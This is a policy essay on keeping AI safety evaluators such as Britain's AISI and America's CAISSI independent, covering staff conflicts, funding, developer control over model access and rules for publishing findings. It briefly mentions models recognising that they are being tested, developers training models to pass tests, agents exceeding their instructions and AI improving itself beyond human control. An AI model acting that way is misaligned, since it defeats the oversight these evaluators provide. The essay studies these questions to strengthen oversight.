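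Companies may also hire officials for their connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for an American senator saw their revenue fall by 24% when the senator left office, although their knowledge of policy had not changed. A developer might similarly value a former tester for her access to old colleagues.

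### Rules for an evaluator's staff

The institution whose interests an official is supposed to serve should pay her, and she should receive no bonus from a developer or from the body she is checking. Shares matter too, because a tester who owns $2 million of shares in her old employer loses $100,000 if her report cuts their value by 5%. She should sell them before she starts. If she can't, she should not work on that company's models.

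An official on secondment needs a written right to return to a job of at least the same grade. This right should exist only between public bodies, because a tester on leave from OpenAI with a guaranteed job there would have a reason to favor the company.

Inspectors who work inside a company should move to a different company every two years or so, with a few months' overlap so that the newcomer can learn where to look. The NRC's seven-year limit would be too long for AI, because several generations of models come out in that time. But if inspectors moved every six months, only the developer's staff would understand its systems.

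Recusal has to cover both former and prospective employers. A new recruit might stay out of tests of her former employer's models for two years, though she could still explain to colleagues how the company works. She should also step aside from work on a developer as soon as she starts discussing a job there. American criminal law already bars federal officials from working on matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating for a job. Evaluators outside government need an equivalent rule, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols.

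American banking law offers a good model for cooling-off periods. A senior examiner who has been in charge of examining one bank for at least two of her last 12 months in the job can't work for that bank for a year after she leaves, but she can work elsewhere in banking. Such a narrow ban would help AI safety bodies recruit testers, whose skills are worth far more in industry. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the American centre should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

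Suppose a tester earns $200,000 at an evaluator but could earn $600,000 at a developer. Working at the evaluator for two years costs her $800,000 in lost pay. A one-year ban on working anywhere in the industry after she leaves could cost her up to $600,000 more. If the ban covered only the company whose tests she had led, she could join a competitor the next day. A separate one-year ban on lobbying her former colleagues would cost her very little, and it would make her less valuable to employers who wanted her only for those friendships.

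Managers will want exceptions to all these rules, sometimes for good reasons. For example, only three people in the country may understand a new kind of model, and two of them may have worked for its developer. The Pentagon's heavy use of waivers suggests that exceptions can easily become routine. The independent authority should get a copy of each waiver, with the reason for it, before the official starts work on the test.

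## Who supplies the money and the access to models

A tester with no shares in a developer and no job offer from one can still worry that her employer will lose funding or access to models. If it publishes something unwelcome, the ministry may cut next year's grant, or the developer may not send its next model. Both can apply this pressure without approaching any member of staff.

### Four ways to pay for an evaluator

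The simplest arrangement is an annual grant from the ministry. Suppose an evaluator gets £60 million a year and has already committed £40 million of it to salaries and rent. If the ministry cuts the grant by 10%, the evaluator loses £6 million, which is 30% of its uncommitted money, and would probably have to cancel new tests. If the ministry was cutting everything else that year, nobody could show that the cut was a punishment.

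A multi-year settlement postpones the threat. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) welcomed Britain's four-year research budgets because they make planning easier. An evaluator that embarrasses a minister in the first year won't need to ask for more money for another three, and Britain will probably have a different minister by then. But in the last year the evaluator is in the same position as an OBR chair who hopes for a second term. A government could avoid this by extending the settlement by a year every year, so that it always covers the next four.

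A settlement is also only a plan, and British departments can generally move money between their own programmes without asking Parliament again. AISI was a directorate of its department, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, so it had no separate budget to defend. The department published its four-year plan in autumn 2025, and Burnham abolished the department in July 2026.

The National Audit Office gets its budget from Parliament. Each year it drafts an estimate with the Comptroller, and a group of MPs called the Public Accounts Commission examines the estimate and puts it to the House of Commons. The commission has to consider the Treasury's advice but doesn't have to follow it, and its only minister is the Leader of the House. A chancellor whose spending the office has criticised therefore can't cut its budget alone.

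Legislators can also use money as pressure. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, threatened to cut that budget by about a third unless the commission changed how it treated the industry. He later recounted this approvingly in a book.

The NRC also shows how a regulator can charge an industry without depending on any one company's goodwill. It recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it licenses. It charges them roughly $300 an hour for its staff's time and an annual fee of more than $5 million per reactor. A reactor's owner can't refuse to pay, and Congress decides how much the commission may spend. Because the industry pays these fees, it still has a reason to lobby for a smaller commission.

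Fees are much more dangerous when companies can choose their regulator. American banks used to have some choice of federal regulator, and the Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks that chose it. A Senate investigation reported in 2011 that Washington Mutual had supplied 12 to 15% of the office's revenue. The office's examiners repeatedly found serious problems with the bank's mortgages, but their managers did little to make the bank fix them. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history.

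An AI evaluator would have even fewer customers. If four developers each paid a quarter of a £60 million budget, any of them could threaten to withdraw £15 million. A law would have to fix the fee and make developers pay it whether or not they submitted a model.

### What happened when drug companies paid for reviews

In the early 1990s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, often took more than two years to review a new drug. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies for each application. In return, the agency promised to review most applications by a deadline, at first 12 months for ordinary drugs and six for the most urgent. The fee for an application with clinical data reached about $4.7 million by the 2026 fiscal year, and fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs.

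A company doesn't get its fee back if the FDA rejects its drug, and the FDA may collect fees only if Congress keeps up its own contribution. But the law authorizing the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its deadlines and other targets with the industry. A single company can't buy a quick approval this way, but the industry as a whole has a say in how fast reviewers work. Until 2002, the fees sped up approvals, but the FDA couldn't spend them on watching for problems with drugs already on sale.

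The reviews did get faster. GAO's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) found that the median time to approve an ordinary new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose slightly, from 3.10% of those approved in the eight years before the fees to 3.47% of those approved in the eight years after. The difference is about one extra withdrawal per 270 approved drugs, which could easily be chance.

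*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that the FDA's approvals bunched up just before its review deadlines. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. The estimate was very imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that they couldn't reproduce the result. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues used more data and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

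Reviewers' haste is a more likely cause of the difference than the difficulty of the drugs or the fee. Difficult drugs do take longer to review, but the comparison group included drugs whose reviews ran past the deadline, and these were presumably at least as difficult. The fee can't explain the difference because companies had paid it for nearly all the drugs in both groups.

Faster approval may still have been worthwhile. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that it saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000 years.

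AI evaluators already work to this kind of deadline, because developers choose their launch dates. An evaluator with ten days to test a model has to report whatever it has found when the ten days are up. Fees would probably make this worse if developers could negotiate for quicker tests in return. If Parliament wanted developers to pay, it would be safer to collect the money as a tax and let the evaluator decide when it had finished.

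### What AISI and CAISSI receive

DSIT, AISI's former parent department, published research plans in 2025 that allocate AISI £60 million a year for four years from April 2026. The plans also list £66 million, apparently for the year before, so the settlement began with a 9% cut. If inflation runs at 2%, the £60 million will buy about 6% less in the fourth year than in the first.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million in October, without saying over how many years. If AISI spends this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it will have £100 million a year in total. 10 Downing Street has also mentioned £500 million of new money for testing advanced AI, but that figure includes cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

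CAISSI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts CAISSI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's, while Transformer puts it at just over a sixth. An eighth fits the official British figure of £60 million, which is about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound. A sixth might come from comparing pounds with dollars without converting them, but that is a guess.

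The British technology industry had lobbied for AISI to get more money. *Budget Bytes*, from the trade body techUK, calls the £120 million a "welcome win". Companies would be unlikely to ask the government to expand AISI if they feared it. They may find its tests useful, or they may prefer it to a regulator that could block a model's release, which AISI can't do.

As part of the same package of spending, OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new state laboratory for AI and biosecurity up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory is separate from AISI, but the credits could be worth more than three years of AISI's original settlement. Narayan, the AI minister, helped to announce them. A minister who wants the credits to keep coming has a reason to hope that AISI stays on good terms with both companies.

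### What a developer can hold back

The public knows little about the terms of the voluntary agreements that give evaluators access to models. Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and didn't explain why.

A developer can limit a test without refusing it.

| What the developer holds back | What the evaluator can't do |
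|---|---|
| The model, until its release | Get faults fixed before customers meet them |
| A version without safeguards | Learn what the model could do for someone who got past them |
| Time, or the number of attempts | Find rare faults |
| The model's written reasoning | Look there for signs that the model recognised the test |
| Details of training | Judge whether the developer trained the model to pass |

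The third row is probably the hardest for outsiders to notice. Suppose an attack gets past a model's safeguards once in 200 attempts. If the developer allows only 50 attempts, there is a 78% chance that none succeeds. With 600 attempts, that chance is only 5%. The evaluator could truthfully report in either case that it found no successful attack, so its report should always state how many attempts it made and who set the limit.

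In Tirole's model of collusion, a firm has to do an inspector favours so that the inspector will hide bad news. A developer that controls access can instead prevent the evaluator from finding the bad news. Access can also be a favour. The developer gives up little by granting it, and an official who wants more of it can truthfully say that she wants it for her work.

### The models that AISI did not get

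In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Four days earlier, American export controls had made Anthropic switch both models off.

On 1 September Anthropic launched a successor, Mythos 5.1, but only for approved organisations in the United States, and AISI did not get access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, says some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked for this. Anthropic said it was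 working with the American government to widen access at home and abroad.

On 7 September, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026) that the committee had asked in July to meet AISI and that AISI had now proposed a date when MPs would be away. In a letter to the committee that month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1. He added that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and could still examine models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps", Mint reports.

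The letter added little to what Anthropic had already announced, but it put the gap on record with a body the ministry can't instruct. Such letters would be more useful if AISI had to send one whenever a developer withheld a model.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI their new models until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard.

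A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". The administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That is a reasonable aim if a model can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power stations, and it need only delay the partners' access. But AISI's main chance to get a fault fixed comes before release, so a short delay can make it miss that chance.

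In October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't name all of them. The White House had reportedly made its request to OpenAI and Anthropic, so access to a Google model doesn't show that AISI had regained access to theirs. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, according to The Indian Express, but he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

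We can't be sure that the US government caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reports only that the company appeared to have complied with its request, and Anthropic declined to comment. But after the export controls in June, Anthropic would have found such a request hard to refuse.

A foreign government can therefore influence what AISI works on without giving it any orders. Sean Cairncross, whose office made the request, had also helped stop CAISSI from publishing its own results. If CAISSI carries out the American review, AISI will have to wait for it, even though AISI has £60 million a year and CAISSI has $10 million. The two bodies have agreed to share research and testing, so AISI might get the American results, but it couldn't check them without the model.

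Dual reporting does little to protect AISI's access to models. AISI can't send Parliament findings about a model it has never seen, and neither Parliament nor the prime minister can overrule the White House. AISI can still test open-weight models, including Chinese ones.

### Europe's power to demand a model

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer. If these don't settle whether the developer is following the rules, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the developer's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

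If a developer with a turnover of $50 billion refused, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of that, or $1.5 billion. The power was only four months old at the start of December, so there was no record yet of how developers respond to it.

The Act might not have helped Europe to test Mythos 5.1 either. It applies to models that companies put on the European market, and Anthropic had offered this one only to American organisations. A law like this can set conditions on sales to Europeans, but it gives the Commission much less power over a model that a company offers only in its own country.

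### Whether compulsion would help

Britain has preferred to ask AI companies to cooperate rather than compel them. In July 2025 an MP asked Kyle, then the technology secretary, whether he would give AISI statutory powers. A junior minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems. In November 2026 Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluating their models.

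Compulsory access would remove a developer's most obvious threat, which is to stop sending models. AISI officials could publish an embarrassing report knowing that the developer would still have to submit its next model. Compulsory access would also stop developers from choosing the country with the most lenient evaluator.

The objection is that developers would do only what the law required. A company might send the finished model at the last minute, with its safeguards on. AISI now gets help from engineers who know where a model is weak, and no law can force them to volunteer their suspicions.

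Compulsion hasn't stopped cooperation in medicine. Drug companies have to submit their trial data, but they also meet FDA reviewers to discuss how to design the trials. They have a strong reason to cooperate because the FDA decides whether they can sell the drug. AISI doesn't approve anything, so a developer would have less to gain from cooperating. The developer would still have some reason to keep talking to AISI, because it would want to hear about faults before criminals found them.

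A law could set a minimum level of access and leave the rest voluntary. For example, it might give AISI the same version of a model as the developer's own safety testers, for at least as long and with at least as many attempts. If the company's testers had 20 days with the safeguards off, AISI would too. The law would also need to guarantee a fixed number of days, perhaps ten, because otherwise a developer could limit AISI by doing less testing itself. Developers could still withhold their engineers' help from an evaluator they disliked, so some of the pressure on AISI would remain.

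The duty should cover every model above a stated level of capability. If ministers could choose which companies to compel, they could use the power against one that had fallen out of favour. AISI should also tell the independent authority when it asked for access to each model, when it received access and what the developer refused.

Even a strict British law might not get AISI access to a model if the White House objected. Suppose the law barred developers from selling a model in Britain until AISI had tested it, and the White House told an American developer not to hand its model over. The developer would probably obey and delay the British launch. But if the delay cost it $5 million a day in sales, it would have a reason to press the White House to allow the test sooner. It has no such reason when it can sell in Britain without a test.

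## Publishing findings and handling secret ones

An evaluator that finds a serious fault in a model can't make anybody fix it, so much of its influence depends on who else learns of the fault. A developer that would ignore a private email may act quickly if its customers are about to read about the fault.

A second reporting line therefore protects the public only if the second authority can publish the finding on its own. In the earlier example, a ministry and an independent authority each buried an embarrassing finding with probability 0.3, and their decisions were unrelated. If either can publish alone, the finding stays hidden with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If the authority can read the finding but needs the ministry's permission to publish, the ministry alone decides, and the probability rises to 0.3. If publication needs both signatures, either can block it, and the probability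 is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, which is worse for the public than having the ministry alone.

An authority that can't publish its findings can still question the minister in private, but the minister can ignore the questions without voters knowing they were asked.

### Three ways to get a report out

The NTSB, the American crash investigator, doesn't need a minister's permission to publish. About a month after a plane crash, it usually issues a preliminary report that gives the basic facts but not the cause. Months later it opens a public docket, an online file of its staff's factual reports, interview transcripts, photographs and test results. The board's members then typically vote on the probable cause in a public meeting, and a member who disagrees can publish a dissent. The staff choose what goes into the docket, so outsiders can't check everything. But they can compare the board's conclusions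 with a lot of the evidence, which nobody outside government can do with AISI's private findings.

Companies that help with an investigation can send the board their own proposed findings, which also go into the docket. But they can't release information from the investigation while it is under way. In June 2024, after Boeing briefed reporters about a panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX, the board punished the company by cutting off its access to the information investigators were gathering.

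Congress also bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit recordings, though the board publishes the relevant parts of the transcripts. The board must normally keep trade secrets confidential, but it may reveal one to protect health and safety, after hearing the company's objections if there is time. An AI evaluator could copy that rule almost word for word.

British official statistics can embarrass a minister as much as a failed AI safety test. A 2008 order normally lets ministers and officials see them no more than 24 hours before publication. Statisticians announce the publication date in advance, and the chief statistician, not the minister, decides what the release contains. A minister can use the 24 hours to prepare an answer, but can't easily suppress a figure that journalists are expecting.

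Even 24 hours of early sight may be too much. In 2017 the Office for National Statistics, which produces the main economic figures, stopped giving ministers early sight of its own releases. Alexander Kurov, Alessio Sancetta and Marketa Halova Wolfe found in *Drift Begone!* that the pound had tended to move in the direction implied by British figures shortly before they came out, and that this stopped after the change. Some traders had apparently been getting leaks. Traders could also profit from early sight of a bad report on a large AI company.

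An AI minister needs to hear about a dangerous fault immediately, because he may have to warn hospitals. The 24-hour limit would therefore suit the public summary of a test, but not the warning to the minister.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, checks how British spies and police use powers such as phone tapping, so most of the material is secret. Under a 2016 law, the commissioner reports every year to the prime minister, who must publish the report and lay it before Parliament. The prime minister can leave out a passage after consulting the commissioner, but has to tell Parliament that something is missing. He must believe that publishing the passage would be against the public interest, or would harm one of the following:

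- national security
- the prevention or detection of serious crime
- the country's economic well-being
- the work of the bodies that the commissioner inspects

This is a better model than the docket for an evaluator that works on weapons. Parliament learns that material was left out, and the commissioner knows what it was. But "against the public interest" could cover almost anything, and a prime minister could argue that any sharp criticism of a spy agency harms its work. The law also sets no fixed deadline for publication. The report for 2021 came out in March 2023, though writing it took up part of that time.

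### The Russia report

The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers who oversee Britain's spy agencies, finished a report on the threat from Russia in March 2019. By law, the committee must send each report to the prime minister before publishing it and remove anything he thinks would harm the agencies' work. After months of discussion with the agencies about what to remove, the committee sent the report to Boris Johnson on 17 October. Its members expected him to clear it in about ten days.

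Parliament dissolved for an election on 6 November, before the report was published. Johnson cleared it on 13 December, the day after he won, but there was no committee to publish it because the committee's membership lapses when Parliament dissolves. The prime minister nominates the new members, and they didn't take their seats until July 2020. They published the report on 21 July, 278 days after their predecessors had sent it to Johnson. His clearance took 57 of those days, and the other 221 passed before a new committee was in place and published it.

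The report criticised the government for not looking for evidence of Russian interference in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The redactions didn't hide this criticism, but the delay kept it from voters until after the election. The government denied holding the report back for political reasons, and new committees had formed slowly after earlier elections too. The rules allowed the delay whether Johnson was hiding something or was just in no hurry.

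A deadline would have made his motives matter less. If the law had given him ten working days to object to particular passages and then required the committee's clerk to publish the rest, the report would have come out on 31 October, six days before Parliament dissolved. The independent authority overseeing an AI evaluator also needs a permanent official who can publish during an election.

### What CAISSI stopped publishing

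CAISSI, whose officials now report informally to the White House, has had trouble publishing since May 2026. That month, its notice of testing agreements with three developers disappeared from the web. White House officials had told it to remove the notice, according to Hindustan Times. In June, Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing model assessments while they carried out Trump's 2 June order.

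According to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order created a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, run by the Treasury and two security agencies. The head of the NSA, one of those agencies, would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. On 30 June Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that its reports helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

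The centre published an assessment of a Chinese model 17 days later, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. On 23 July the centre and AISI published a joint report on another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. There is no evidence that Budd's letter caused the change.

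The halt was therefore less complete than many reports suggest. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but NIST's list of updates also includes an item on a third Chinese model, GLM-5.3, which came out in August. The list includes no assessment of an American model after June. Its only two reports that focus on an American model before release are joint ones with AISI from late 2024. Since then American models have appeared mainly for comparison with Chinese ones. The June instruction may have delayed all reports for about five weeks, or it may have applied only to American models.

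Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask why officials had blocked the reports. Khanna (2026) also asked whether the centre would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda, since it had reportedly stopped publishing those results. In 2025 the centre found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The main findings on GLM-5.2 don't mention propaganda.

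Under the administration's AI plan, the centre was to publish such evaluations "as appropriate", which left the choice to the officials Khanna was questioning. He asked for a reply by 1 September. Lutnick doesn't appear to have replied publicly, and Khanna, whose party was in the minority, couldn't compel him.

Publishing reports on only one country's models can mislead people even if every report is accurate. Suppose the centre tests ten American and ten Chinese models and finds serious faults in four of each. If it publishes only the Chinese results, readers will see four faulty Chinese models and no faulty American ones. The DeepSeek announcement included a statement by Lutnick that "American AI dominates". The test results gave this some support. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared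 with 8% for the American models. But British rules on official statistics would have kept a minister's statement like this out of the statisticians' release.

The centre has a fair reason to treat the two groups differently. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, whereas an American developer lends its unreleased model in confidence. That reason gets much weaker once the model is on sale. AISI published its findings on Mythos quickly, and Anthropic still gave the institute its next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

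The White House's testing framework is even less open. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra only because Sam Altman mentioned it.

CAISSI still publishes advice on methods. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asks for comments on a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps its users. In October CAISSI and two security agencies published voluntary guidance for developers on incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. The three bodies ask developers to share details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. No comparable rule applies to the government's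 own test results.

### AISI's letter on self-improving AI

On 30 November Burnham read from a letter by AISI to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other Commons committees. AISI published the letter the same day at his request. In it, AISI warned that AI could soon improve itself without human involvement, and that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* also reports AISI's warning that signs of self-improvement might appear only after the process had begun.

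The letter was unusually frank for a government body, and Burnham deserves credit for making it public. But it also helped him, because he wanted the G20 countries to agree on limits for AI during Britain's presidency in 2027 and had just announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. It would have been a better test of his openness if AISI had written that the government's own plans for AI agents in benefit offices were unsafe.

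If he had withheld such a letter, a journalist could have requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, but only if they suspected it existed. The department could have refused on the grounds that the letter concerned national security or a policy still under discussion, unless the public interest favoured releasing it.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, depends less on a prime minister's discretion. It draws on two years of tests and found that the safeguards of every system AISI had tested could be bypassed in some way. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology promised that the report would become a regular publication. People are more likely to notice a missing regular report than a missing letter they had never heard of. But the promise had no legal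 force, and the department that made it no longer exists.

### Real secrets and embarrassing ones

Evaluators have several good reasons to keep details secret. In most cases they can remove the dangerous part and still publish the conclusion.

| Reason | What to leave out | What to publish | When the reason ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe for harm | Materials, steps and prompts | That the model gave usable help, and how long it took to get it | Perhaps never |
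| Unpatched flaw | How the attack works | That there is a serious flaw, and when the developer heard of it | When the developer fixes it, or after a fixed period |
| Trade secret | Details of design and training | The test result | When the information becomes public |
| Secret test questions | The questions | The scores | When the evaluator retires the test |

If a developer trains a model on the questions in a test, a high score no longer means much. Scale AI therefore held back the data for DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it built with CAISSI. It could still report that the best models got about 67% right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

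An embarrassed minister usually wants to hide the conclusion. A minister who objects to publishing the sentence "the safeguards failed in six hours", but not to publishing the prompts in the appendix, is probably worried about embarrassment rather than about helping terrorists.

Sometimes the conclusion itself is dangerous to publish. If a report names the one chatbot that will help with anthrax, attackers learn which one to use. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the evaluator can delay publication until the developer fixes it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a warning reaches attackers and defenders at the same time, but silence may leave only the defenders ignorant. CAISSI officials evidently thought a warning was worth giving when they published the finding that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

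Officials can also leave a report unpublished even if it contains no obvious secret. In October 2024, teams at a security conference in Virginia found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. NIST finished a report on the exercise near the end of Biden's presidency but didn't publish it. MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) suggests the report might have conflicted with the new administration's policies. This is weak evidence of political suppression, partly because Biden's officials may have had time to publish the report themselves.

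### Rules for publishing a test

The evaluator should publish a short summary of every test by a fixed date, without asking anyone's permission. A sensible date would be the day the model goes on sale, or 30 days after the test ends if customers already have the model. The evaluator should also enter each test in a register when the test begins, and show the register to the independent authority. Otherwise an official could hide a finding by never finishing the report.

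Suppose AISI finishes testing a model on 1 March and the developer releases it on 20 March without fixing a serious flaw. That day, AISI would publish a summary saying that the safeguards against hacking had a serious flaw, without explaining how to exploit it. It would then have 90 days, until 18 June, to publish an outline of the attack, whether or not the developer had fixed the flaw. Google's security researchers have long given software companies the same deadline. The exact prompts could stay secret for longer.

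If an evaluator misses its deadline, the independent authority should be able to publish the summary itself, because unenforced deadlines are of little use. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to report results within a year of finishing. But Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in 2020 that only 41% of 4,209 such trials had reported on time, and the government hadn't fined anyone.

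Secret details would go in a classified annex, which both authorities would receive on the same day. Five Democratic senators proposed the same format in August, when they asked the administration to explain its limits on access to AI models in an unclassified reply, "with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

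People who read a secret annex can also find themselves unable to assess it or voice their doubts publicly. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few members of Congress told about a secret surveillance programme, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying he couldn't properly assess it because he wasn't allowed to consult his staff or outside experts. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope, and the public learned of his doubts more than two years later. The independent authority therefore needs technical staff with security clearance, and it needs the right to say publicly that it objects to a redaction, without revealing the redacted material.

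The US House of Representatives has a stronger rule. If its intelligence committee votes to release a secret, the president has five days to object, and the full House can then overrule him. In 2018 the committee's Republicans used this procedure to release a memo criticising the FBI, which complained that the memo left out important facts. An overseer with this power can publish selectively, so it would be safer to let the authority release what the evaluator wrote but not the authority's own version.

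Developers should be able to correct facts but not conclusions. If the summary says an attack worked 12 times in 200 attempts and the logs show nine, the evaluator should change the number. If the developer thinks nine is too few to call the safeguards "weak", it can say so in a reply, as companies do in the NTSB's docket. A developer that doesn't answer within its five days should lose its chance to comment before publication, so that it can't delay the summary by staying silent.

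The evaluator should also log every redaction, recording who requested it, why, and when it expires. The independent authority would see the whole log, and the public would see the totals. For example, AISI might report that it had withheld six of 40 findings, four because of unpatched flaws and two because they contained dangerous instructions. If the same four were still withheld a year later, MPs could ask why. The minister could still insist on a redaction to protect national security, but he would have to sign for it, and the authority would know what he had removed.

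## Choosing and equipping the independent authority

To publish a finding over a minister's objection, the independent authority has to be hard for the minister to dismiss, defund or ignore. The table compares six existing or proposed kinds of body that might receive an evaluator's findings.

| Body | Who appoints it | Can it demand documents? | Can it see secrets? | Technical staff | How to disable it |
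|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons committee | MPs, in proportion to party strength | Yes, but it can't compel ministers | Rarely | A few advisers | Answer late, or call an election |
| GAO, Congress's audit office | The president names its head from Congress's list | Yes, and it can sue agencies | Mostly, with limits on intelligence | More than 100 science and technology specialists | Cut its budget |
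| National Audit Office | The Commons votes on its head | Yes, from government | Yes | Mainly auditors | Hard without Parliament's help |
| US commission, such as the privacy board | The president, with the Senate's consent | Yes, from agencies | Yes | Few | Dismiss members or leave seats empty |
| British statutory regulator | Usually a minister | Yes, from companies | If its staff have clearance | As many as it can hire | Replace its chair |
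| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Only through the Commission | Some confidential company data | The members are the experts | Ignore its alerts |

The audit offices are best at getting records. The National Audit Office has a legal right to any government document it reasonably needs. GAO can take an agency to court, but it has sued over access to records only once. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for the records of a group that had drawn up energy policy, and a judge ruled that it had no standing. Congress strengthened GAO's right to sue in 2017.

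Neither office could easily tell whether AISI or CAISSI had tested a model well, but either could find out whether an evaluator had dropped a test halfway through and who had asked it to. The law bars the National Audit Office from questioning the merits of a policy's aims. That limit matters little here, because ministers should decide what risk is acceptable.

GAO also depends on Congress for money. In 2025, while it was investigating whether the Trump administration was illegally withholding funds, a House committee approved a bill that would have cut its budget by about half. Congress eventually left the budget roughly unchanged.

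A regulator could do more with a finding than any of the others. The Commons business committee wants one that could pause risky training or forbid a model's release, according to the Society for Computers & Law. IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* describes a rival proposal, from a committee of MPs and peers, for a single body that would oversee the whole AI industry and could impose sanctions. But developers may show an evaluator less if it passes everything to a regulator. Ministers also usually choose a regulator's chair. In January 2025 British ministers who wanted faster growth pushed out the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, which polices mergers and monopolies. They replaced him, at first temporarily, with a former head of Amazon's British business, and didn't need to change the law to do so.

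### The privacy board that lost its quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether the American government respects people's privacy when it fights terrorism. It has a form of dual reporting, because it must report to both the president and Congress. Its reports must be public as far as possible, with any secrets in an annex. No party can hold more than three of its five seats, and its members can read classified files.

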